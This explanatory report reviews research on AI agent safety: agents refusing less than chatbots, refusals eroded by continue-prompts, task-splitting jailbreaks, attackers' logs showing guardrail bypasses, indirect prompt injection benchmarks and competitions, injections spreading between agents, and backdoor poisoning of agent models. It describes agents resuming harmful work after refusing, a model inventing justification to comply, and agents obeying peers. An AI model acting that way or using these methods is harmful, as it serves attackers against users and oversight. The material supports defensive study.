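Models can often recognise a harmful agent task when prompted to look for it. Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity to the system prompt. Under the jailbreak, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.7% to 29.4%, while Mistral Large 2's barely changed, at 79.5%. Saha and colleagues told coding agents to check the request and the existing files for possible harm before starting. Compliance with the malicious multi-file projects fell by roughly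 19 to 43 percentage points in four models and almost not at all in a fifth, Qwen3-235B.

This suggests that GPT-4o, at least, could tell that the tasks were harmful but did not act on that knowledge as an agent unless reminded. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote their jailbreak without the extra instruction in mind, and an attacker who knew about the instruction could adapt the jailbreak.

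All of this evidence is indirect. None of these studies ran a proper test of the explanation, which would train two copies of a model, one with examples of agents refusing and one without, and compare the gap between chat and agent refusal rates in each.

### Where the goal sits and how the agent acts

Chiang and colleagues looked for causes in the agent program instead. They started with GPT-4o as a plain chatbot and added the parts of an OpenHands web agent one at a time, repeating the same harmful requests at each stage. They sorted the responses by hand, separating clear refusals from cases where the agent objected but acted anyway. They also recorded whether the agent made a workable harmful plan or completed the task.

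| Set-up | Clear refusals | Workable harmful plans | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% | 0% | – |
| Goal also placed in the system prompt | 93.3% | 6.7% | – |
| Actions also chosen one step at a time | 73.3% | 26.7% | – |
| Full agent, with a history of actions and pages | 53.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Full agent on real websites | 10.0% | 30.0% | 3.3% |

Chiang and colleagues blame three design features, which correspond to the second, third and fourth rows of the table. The first is that many web agents copy the user's goal into the system prompt so that the model doesn't lose track of it over a long task. A harmful request placed among the developer's rules may look as if the developer had approved it. Chiang and colleagues instead suggest that safety training rarely includes user requests in that position, so the model has not learned to refuse them there.

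The second feature is choosing actions step by step. A model that plans the whole job in advance has to process all of it, whereas one that picks only the next click may never evaluate where the clicks lead. When the goal was in the system prompt, planning in advance lowered clear refusals by 10 points and working step by step lowered them by 20. Neither made any difference when the goal was only in the user's message. The two features therefore seem to work together, so it would be wrong to add up the rows as separate contributions.

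The third feature is the running record of what the agent has done and seen. Adding it lowered clear refusals by another 20 points, though workable harmful plans rose by less than 7 points.

Chiang and colleagues ran ten requests three times each on one model, so each row represents only 30 runs. They describe the increase from moving the goal as significant, but it amounts to two runs out of 30, and both could have come from the same request. The drop from 30 clear refusals to 16 across the whole agent is much harder to attribute to chance. This evidence is too weak to rank the three features, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on a larger scale.

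OpenHands also paraphrases the user's request before passing it on, and turning this off raised clear refusals from 53.3% to 66.7%. The paraphrase sometimes made a harmful request sound milder or added details the user had not supplied.

Chiang and colleagues had also suspected that agents comply more readily on mock-up websites because they can tell that the sites are fake. The last row of the table is evidence against this, since the agent clearly refused only 10% of the time on real sites. It completed only 3.3% of the tasks there because real pages were too complicated for it, an accidental protection that better browsing skills would remove.

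### Refusals that do not last

A refusal usually ends a chat exchange unless the user tries again, but an agent may keep working with the refusal in its history. In the logs of their coding agents, Saha and colleagues found models that refused at first and then complied. The OpenHands program responded to the refusal with an automatic message to continue. The model then started planning, recast the job as an educational demonstration, and expanded it over several steps into a full program. Chiang and colleagues saw web agents apologise and decline, then later carry out the request.

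This is a flaw in the loop as much as in the model. The program treats a refusal like any other unfinished step and prompts the model again, so the attack succeeds if the model gives in even once. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each decision is independent, the chance that it refuses five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real decisions are not independent, because an earlier refusal stays in the prompt and may make the next one more likely, but the logs are consistent with repeated prompting making eventual compliance more likely.

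A long run can also work against the attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that jailbroken models often begin a harmful answer and then recover. In chat the recovery may come too late, because the user has already read the harmful part. An agent that stops halfway through a fraud may have done nothing useful for the fraudster if the damage would have come in the later steps.

### Harm that no single step reveals

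A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises the harm, and an agent often receives its task in parts. Saha and colleagues found that the GPT-4.1 agent's attack success rate was 15.0% when requests named a type of attack and 49.0% when they described the same kind of behaviour in neutral terms. The rate rose for all seven models. Existing code also raised GPT-4.1's rate, from 32.0% in an empty folder to 88.0% in a folder with one unfinished malicious file, apparently because the job then looked like ordinary code completion. However, a success is less serious when the attacker already has most of a malicious program, because the agent's help adds less.

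When asked directly for a dangerous action, the three robot systems complied in only 5, 1 and 3 of 35 attempts, but they complied in 35, 32 and 34 when the request described the movements and left out the harmful purpose. Robey and colleagues observe that walking forward is harmless unless someone is in the way, so whether a command is safe depends on the robot's surroundings. More refusal training on commands alone would not fix this, because the commands don't describe those surroundings.

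Attackers can exploit the same weakness by splitting up a task. *TRACE* (Zeng, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) automates this against agents that operate a computer. It divides a harmful task into steps that mostly look innocent, and applies other jailbreak techniques to any step the agent still refuses. On AdvCUA, a set of long tasks modelled on real intrusions, it succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 54% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. On AgentHazard, a second benchmark, it succeeded 97% of the time against both.

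Comparison with older attacks suggests that splitting a request into smaller tasks doesn't by itself explain TRACE's success. Two of the older attacks also split tasks. Against the same two agents on AgentHazard, the better one had success rates of 62% and 72%, compared with 48% and 40% for a method that steers a conversation without splitting. On AdvCUA, its rates fell to 27% and 15%. The other splitting method reached 4% and 8% there, no better than the conversational one. Splitting hides the harm, but it also makes the job harder to complete, because later steps depend on files and settings that earlier steps have to create. TRACE keeps track of these dependencies and resumes after a failure, which probably explains much of its lead on the longer tasks.

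Zeng and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of what has changed since 2024. In the AgentHarm tests, one recycled template raised the harm scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to around 70%. On AdvCUA, AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreak designed for chatbots, never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 8% of the time against Opus 4.8. Some of the difference may be due to better safety training, but AdvCUA's tasks are also much harder, and on AgentHazard AutoDAN-Turbo still reached 41% and 37% against the same two models, respectively. This comparison tested the two 2026 models only under attack, so it does not show how often they refuse a plain malicious request. The AgentHarm and BrowserART scores provide little evidence about this either, because they come from 2024 models.

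### What attackers' own logs show

Real attackers often don't need elaborate techniques. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Cisco's security research group Talos (2026) studied prompt logs that criminals had left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and found no sophisticated encoding. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the target system, which the models often accepted without checking. Calling the work a security competition or a bug bounty also succeeded in many cases.

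In one log, a man running a bulk-mail operation asked a model about sending messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but when he claimed that the recipients were his own former users, it reversed its judgement and invented an explanation for the evidence against him. Competing objectives may explain part of this. A simpler problem is that the model cannot tell a company testing its own servers from a thief attacking someone else's, because both can send exactly the same request. If it refused both, it would be useless to the people who defend those systems.

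Tasks in the logs were also split across several sessions and files. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the clearest case, an attack toolkit called Hephaestus. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents with different roles, so that none of them held the full objective. TRACE, by contrast, splits the task but gives all the pieces to one agent. An agent that sees only its own piece can't work out the purpose, however carefully it reads its history.

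Agents also sometimes refuse too late. A novice building a tool to flood websites with traffic told the model that he was testing his home network. The model objected more strongly as his real purpose became obvious, but by then it had written the basic tool, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. Stopping partway through a coding task, unlike stopping partway through a fraud, can leave the attacker with a working tool.

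Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection". The logs can't show how often that is true, because they come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, and people who gave up after a firm refusal would have left little to find. Talos also reports no overall count of requests or refusals. In one logged case where the refusal held, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

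## How can web pages, tool results and other agents take over an agent?

The attackers in Talos's logs were the agents' own users. In an indirect prompt injection, the user wants nothing harmful, and an outsider puts instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent has to read to do its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes could hijack every agent that summarises it.

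### From a web page to an action

Suppose the Lisbon hotel's page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to list this hotel first. When the user asks for a comparison of three hotels, the agent fetches the page, and the program pastes its text, including the hidden instruction, into the prompt after the user's request. Both the request and the instruction affect the probability of each next token through the same calculation. If the instruction's influence is strong enough, the model lists this hotel first, and the user sees a comparison with no sign of the reason.

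The damage can be worse when the model's next output is a tool call. The program checks that the call names a real tool and has the right format, then runs it. Nothing in the call shows whether the user or the page prompted it.

Programs use special tokens to mark where a tool result begins and ends, but these markers are only more tokens in the prompt. Training a model to give less weight to instructions inside a tool result makes it less likely to obey them, but doesn't rule it out. A database can avoid SQL injection by receiving commands and user text separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, and designs that impose one do it in the software around the model. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

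An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads, because some tasks require it to act on text that someone else wrote. For example, a user may ask it to follow the set-up steps in a project's documentation or deal with the requests in this morning's email.

### From InjecAgent to personal agents

Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, were early attempts to measure indirect injection in agents that call tools. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the benchmark's original evaluation of 30 models, an agent running on GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither benchmark covers coding agents or agents that operate a computer's screen. Neither requires the attack to stay hidden from the user or receives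 regular updates. A fixed set of attacks can soon understate the risk, because developers learn to block those attacks while attackers move on to others.

ClawSafety, Wei and Zhang's benchmark from April 2026, tests personal agents with high privileges. It mainly tests OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers with access to their files and email. Each of the 120 cases simulates a workplace with named colleagues and documents. The hostile text is on a web page, in an email from a trusted sender, or in a skill file, which holds standing instructions for a particular job. The agent encounters this text at about turn 46 of a 64-turn conversation, after doing ordinary work. The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority result. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action.

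| Model on OpenClaw | Overall | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |

Every model was most vulnerable to skill files and least vulnerable to web pages. Skill files aren't necessarily the greatest risk in practice, because an attacker needs some way into the workspace to plant one, while anyone can publish a web page. Vulnerability also depended on the type of harm. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action, but it leaked data in 65% of the cases that tested for leaks. GPT-5.1 forwarded credentials or took destructive actions in 60% to 63% of the relevant cases.

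The rates are high partly because the researchers refined their attacks against leading models. They reflect a patient attacker who knows the workplace well, and are little guide to how often an average malicious page succeeds. Longer conversations also helped the attacker. On a sample of eight financial cases, increasing the number of turns from 10 to 64 raised the attack success rate from 50.0% to 77.5% against Sonnet and from 75.0% to 95.0% against GPT-5.1.

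Wei, Zhang and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 in two other agent programs, where attacks succeeded 48.6% and 45.8% of the time. They conclude that safety depends on the program as well as the model. That is plausible, and Chiang and colleagues' results support it, but these figures are weak evidence. The per-channel percentages for these two programs correspond to whole numbers out of 24 cases, not the 40 used with OpenClaw, so the comparison may not cover the same cases. With samples this small, the 8.6-point gap could also be chance.

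Three web attacks on Sonnet 4.6 looked alike and targeted the same kind of information, but two gave the agent an order and one stated a false finding as fact. Sonnet identified both orders as suspicious, although it repeated the planted value in one of its warnings. It treated the false finding as true and copied it into a report for a senior manager. Three cases can't establish a rule, but even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not have stopped the false finding, because an agent has to rely on some of the data it reads.

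### The public competitions

Benchmarks contain only the attacks their creators thought of. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has paid members of the public to find new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025, in which participants tried to make anonymised agents break their policies, either by talking to them directly or by planting text in outside data. Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition limited to the second method, indirect injection. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and give the user a final answer that concealed it.

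| | Spring 2025 competition | Competition published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the earlier competition and 3.2% in the later one, but the rules were so different that the similarity means little.

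In the 2025 competition, participants successfully attacked every model repeatedly. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones, and the gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These rates are well above 3.4%, probably because they count successes per session and a session can include several attempts. Participants also chose which scenarios and routes to attack, so some of the gap may reflect easier targets. Still, the nearly fivefold difference suggests that the models resisted direct attacks from users better than attacks hidden in documents.

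In the later competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule lowered these rates considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the other criteria, which gives the 8.5% rate. If users don't read the agent's final answer closely, 16% is the more relevant number.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called ordinary tools (4.8%), followed by screen-operating agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

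Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But the rates are averages that include many failed experiments by people of varying skill, so an expert who starts from a proven attack should do better than these rates suggest.

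Gray Swan has continued the competition, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also launched a public bounty for injections against agent programs in commercial use, which should answer some of the questions about realism.

### Model size, reasoning and transfer

A larger or more capable model is not reliably safer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, yet it was not correspondingly harder to attack. In the later competition, models that scored higher on a hard science test tended to have lower attack success rates (correlation −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Training seems to matter more than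 capability. Within the Claude 4.5 family, however, larger models were safer, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps models resist injections is mixed. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust in the 2025 tests, but longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without. Anthropic found larger effects in September 2026, but in both directions. Against a strong automated attacker in coding tasks, reasoning cut the success rate on Claude Sonnet 5 from 40.3% to 19.5% but raised it on Opus 5 from 84.9% to 90.9%. In computer-use tasks, it cut Opus 5's rate from 3.57% to 0.18%. Reasoning often gives a model a chance to notice an injection, but the model can still miss it.

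Attacks that succeed on one model often work on others, especially if the first model is hard to break. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. These results may overstate transfer, because participants adapted attacks that had already worked elsewhere. Still, it is reasonable to expect a serious attacker to develop attacks on the most robust model available and then use them widely.

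Some attacks also needed little change from one task to another. The largest group of near-identical attacks presented the task as a simulation with its own controls. Its 63 attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A weakness shared by so many developers' models is unlikely to come from one company's training mistake, and Dziemian and colleagues argue that it requires defences outside the model.

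### When the message comes from another agent

Many systems divide work among several agents, so one agent's output becomes another's input. If an instruction on a web page hijacks the agent that reads it, that agent can pass the instruction on in a message that looks like a routine part of their work.

Researchers ran 18 models as agents and tried to make each one install malware. A direct injection worked on 94.4% of the models and a poisoned document store on 83.3%. Every model complied when another agent made the same request.

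The percentages correspond to 17 of the 18 models for direct injection, 15 for the document store and all 18 for requests from a peer agent. The finding that models obey a peer after refusing the same direct request therefore rests on one model, which is weak evidence that models trust their peers too much. The results better support the conclusion that nearly all the models were easy to compromise by any route. The experiment also assumes that the attacker already controls one agent and that the target agent can install software. Coding agents often can. Controlling a peer is a more demanding assumption, though an injected web page might be enough to achieve it.

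The Agent Smith simulation, published in 2024, placed up to a million agents in random pairwise chats and gave one of them a specially optimised image. The image passed from partner to partner until almost all the agents behaved harmfully. The number of infected agents can at most double in each round, so it takes at least 20 rounds to go from one to a million (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million). Growth slows towards the end, when most infected agents meet partners that are already infected.

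The simulation differs from most real systems. Its agents all ran the same small open-weight model, so one image could work on every agent, and they passed images to random partners. Working agents mostly exchange text about a particular job, with partners that the system's designer chose. The shared model is a smaller difference than it first appears, because a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and the competition results show that attacks can also transfer between models. The simulation shows that an attack could spread by itself under favourable conditions, but not how quickly it would spread through a real company's agents.

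### Attacks on products in July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The agent started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but didn't check that the click was real, so another extension could fake one. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical for users who had allowed the agent to act without asking.

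The software around the model presented a forged request as genuine, whereas in a usual prompt injection the model itself mistakes a web page's instruction for the user's. Unlike the shared stream of text, this is an ordinary bug that developers can fix by checking where the click came from. The attacker also has to persuade the user to install a malicious extension.

An independent researcher's test of Claude Code the same month is closer to the hotel example. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) asked the agent to summarise a small code repository. In some runs, the agent ran untrusted code without asking. In others, it looked more carefully and refused, or safety classifiers triggered. Ten runs by one person can't give a reliable success rate, but they show that an innocent request for a summary could lead to a harmful action in a current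 product. The researcher thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than the earlier Opus 4.8.

### Injection rates in autumn 2026

A low success rate for one attempt can be misleading if the attacker can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 0.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is about 5.8%. Anthropic reports 4.8% for Opus 5, whose single-attempt rate was 0.4%. Assuming independence can overestimate the danger by much more. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a single-attempt rate of 17.8% in one screen-operating test, according to VentureBeat. The formula predicts a chance of success above 99% within 25 attempts, but the reported figure after 200 was 78.6%, evidently because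 attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed on every attempt in others.

The table shows results for Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's card of 1 September. The first two columns of figures are from tests without safeguards designed specifically against injection.

| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Success with repeated attempts | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 attempts | Not tested |
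| Coding, original automated attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios after 200 attempts | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios after 200 attempts | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios after 200 attempts | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios after 10 attempts | 0 of 110 |

The huge differences come mostly from the attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark replays 1,804 attacks from its competitions. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker called Shade gets 200 tries at each scenario. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same coding scenarios it later attacked, an advantage few real attackers would have. But the rise from 9% to 57% with a stronger attacker shows that a good result against one attacker is weak evidence of how an agent will do against another.

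Many of the successful attacks worked against an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Anthropic uses a classifier to stop people misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking, and when it triggers, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Against the stronger Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a success. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier could have diverted the most dangerous injections to Opus 4.8. For users, it hardly matters which model failed, since the safeguard against hacking misuse left them with a model that was easier to hijack.

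On the Gray Swan benchmark, the best non-Anthropic model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared, so resistance to injection and refusal of harmful requests don't necessarily improve together. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2, the successor to the model in the table.

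The tests keep changing. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The same model's rate was 4.8% in the September card, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reported. The set-up had also changed, because older models could now answer some of the requests, but newer attacks are a likely reason for much of the increase.

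## How is a backdoor trained into an agent's model?

A backdoored model has already learned the attacker's instruction, so the text it reads only has to contain the trigger. A prompt injection has to contain the instruction itself, which the model may recognise and refuse. If the name of a hotel chain makes a booking agent misdirect its payments, the chain's harmless web page can trigger the attack, and a filter that scans the page for suspicious instructions will find none.

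Not every backdoor is in the model: *BackdoorAgent* (2026) also covers attacks through an agent's memory and tools.

### A formal definition

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of coding agents, define a successful backdoor by two conditions. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

f\*(x) ≈ f₀(x)

f\*(t(x)) = b

Here f₀ is the original model, f\* is the backdoored one, and x is any clean input (one without the trigger). t(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and b is the behaviour the attacker chose, which is text in a chatbot and can be a tool call in an agent.

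Two rates measure how well a backdoor meets these conditions:

Attack success rate = P( f\*(t(x)) = b )

False-trigger rate = P( f\*(x) = b )

Suppose testers give the booking agent 500 requests with the trigger and 10,000 without it. If the agent misdirects the payment in 450 of the requests with the trigger and 2 of those without it, its attack success rate is 90% and its false-trigger rate is 0.02%. The attacker wants the false-trigger rate as close to zero as possible, because misfires expose the backdoor. Even at 0.02%, a million ordinary bookings would include 200 misdirected payments, and some of those customers would complain.

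Like backdoor triggers, the optimised strings used in jailbreaks are unusual inputs that make a model misbehave. A jailbreak string exploits a weakness the model already had, whereas a backdoor trigger works only on a poisoned model. Researchers can test this by giving the trigger to an unpoisoned copy of the model.

### Why ordinary performance tests miss it

Performance tests use clean inputs, on which a backdoored model is designed to behave normally. If the trigger appears in one ordinary request in a million, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, one bad result would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the same reason that scanning models for backdoors is difficult.

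In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared poisoned and clean versions of small models that they trained to write computer commands. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean model 58.3%. After training as agents, the poisoned models wrote exactly the right command 11.5% of the time and the clean model 11.9%. These scores are too close to identify the poisoned models. Syros and colleagues found that a backdoored model can even outperform the original, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring model may pick the backdoored one.

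Some triggers are common enough to turn up in a test, but testers will still miss the backdoor if the behavior they cause looks like something a normal agent might do.

### Three kinds of agent backdoor

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, worked out what an agent's loop adds to the attacker's options. At each step, an agent chooses a thought and an action with the probability:

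P( next thought and action | request, earlier thoughts and actions, observations so far )

An ordinary backdoor in a chatbot links a trigger in the user's message to a bad answer. In an agent, the trigger can also arrive later in an observation, and the attacker can corrupt any step the agent takes. Yang and colleagues name three types of attack.

| Type | Where the trigger appears | What the backdoor changes |
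|---|---|---|
| Query attack | The user's request | The agent's steps and the final result |
| Observation attack | Something the agent reads while working | The later steps and the final result |
| Thought attack | The type of task, in their example | An intermediate step only; the final answer stays correct |

With a query attack, the booking agent might search only one hotel chain whenever the user asks for Lisbon. With an observation attack, it would search normally but always choose that chain if it appeared in the results. With a thought attack, it might book the right hotel but pass the traveller's details through a translation service that the attacker controls. The user would have no reason to investigate because the booking would be correct.

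Yang and colleagues tested the first two types on a shopping agent running on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The backdoor made the agent favour one brand of sports shoe. They added different numbers of poisoned examples to the training data and tested each attack on 100 shopping requests.

| Poisoned examples | Share of all training examples | Success, trigger in request | Success, trigger in search results |
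|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.1% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 100% | 78% |

An agent without a backdoor sometimes buys that brand anyway, which explains the 9% in the first row. Triggers in the search results were harder to learn, probably because they appear within a long observation and the agent has to change its behavior halfway through the task.

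With 50 poisoned examples, the agent bought products that matched users' requests less well. The match score fell from 61.8 to 48.3 in the query attack and from 54.8 to 40.0 in the observation attack. The agent still completed purchases about as often as before, so a user would have to compare products to notice anything wrong.

Yang and colleagues also report that the query attack somewhat harmed performance on unrelated tasks, but their evidence is thin. On questions about a knowledge graph, a kind of database, the most heavily poisoned model scored 12.2, while two clean models scored 14.2 and 18.0. The poisoned model was 2.0 points below the weaker clean model, a smaller gap than the 3.8 points between the two clean models.

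For the thought attack, researchers trained a second Llama model to use one particular translation tool. As the share of training examples using that tool increased, the agent called it more often, while its task success rate stayed about the same. This is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because preferring one tool is normal behaviour and the trigger is a whole category of tasks. It becomes an attack only if the tool is hostile, for example because its owner records everything it translates. Every answer in the training data can be correct, which makes the poisoning very hard to spot.

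An attacker usually has to deliver a secret trigger themselves. If the trigger is a common request, such as one for shoes or a translation, ordinary users activate the backdoor without knowing it, and the attacker can profit from all of them.

Yang and colleagues tried one existing detection method, which looks for unusual activations in the agent's thoughts. When set to flag 5% of clean examples, it missed at least 95% of the query attacks and all of the observation attacks. Even when given the trigger's exact location, it missed more than 80% of the query attacks. The agents were weak by current standards, but this failure does not depend on a weak model. In a long chain of thoughts, the attacker's influence may amount to only a few words.

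### BadAgent and triggers in the environment

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by how the trigger reaches the agent. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's input, which requires access to the deployed agent. In a passive attack, the attacker hides the trigger in the environment, for example on a web page or in a product listing, and waits for the agent to find it. An active attack resembles Yang and colleagues' query attack, except that the attacker, rather than an unsuspecting user, supplies the trigger.

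Wang and colleagues tested backdoors on three tasks. An operating-system agent learned to download and run malicious software, a web-browsing agent learned to click a hidden button, and a shopping agent learned to buy a particular product. The operating-system attack was active and the other two were passive. They used three open-weight models with 6, 7 and 13 billion parameters and two low-compute fine-tuning methods, which adjust only a small part of the model.

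| Task | Type of attack | Attack success rate | Success without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Active | 85–100% | 0% |
| Web browsing | Passive | 91–100% | 0% |
| Web shopping | Passive | 94–100% | 0% |

These rates come from heavy poisoning. Wang and colleagues state that they poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, but their main figures for the 6-billion-parameter model are identical to those they list elsewhere for 100%. When they reduced the share to 20%, the success of the operating-system attack depended on the fine-tuning method, at 35% with one and 100% with the other.

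The backdoors were also imperfectly hidden, since they sometimes hurt performance on clean tasks. With one fine-tuning method, the smallest model's rate of correct steps on clean shopping tasks fell from 100% to 86.4%, though the change was small in most other cases. The tests were small too. All the operating-system success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases.

Fine-tuning the backdoored models on clean data, as developers might when adapting a published model to their own task, did little to remove the backdoors. Attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that their results may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for other tasks. They also assume an attacker who fully controls the fine-tuning that plants the backdoor and then only has to persuade someone to use the model.

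### A fixed count or a fixed share?

Attackers who can only post text on the internet have a harder job, because their poison makes up a tiny part of the pretraining data. For years, researchers described the amount of poison needed as a percentage of that data. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text and attackers would need proportionally more poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not.

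A poisoned document contained about 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard rule for making good use of computing power. The share of poison is therefore:

Share = 420,000 ÷ (20 × number of parameters)

The last column below shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if success depended on poisoning the same share of the training data as for the smallest model.

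| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

The largest model needed 250 documents, whereas a fixed share of the training data would have been 5,417. For a corpus of 12 trillion tokens, a thousand times the size of the smallest one, an attacker would need 250,000 documents if the required share stayed constant, but still only 250 if the required number did. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment.

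This result is probably because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the greater amount of clean text they are trained on. Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training updates that include poison to learn the backdoor. In their further experiment, packing many poisoned examples into the same update made each one less effective.

The pattern held when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request, in effect building in a jailbreak. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave a similar result.

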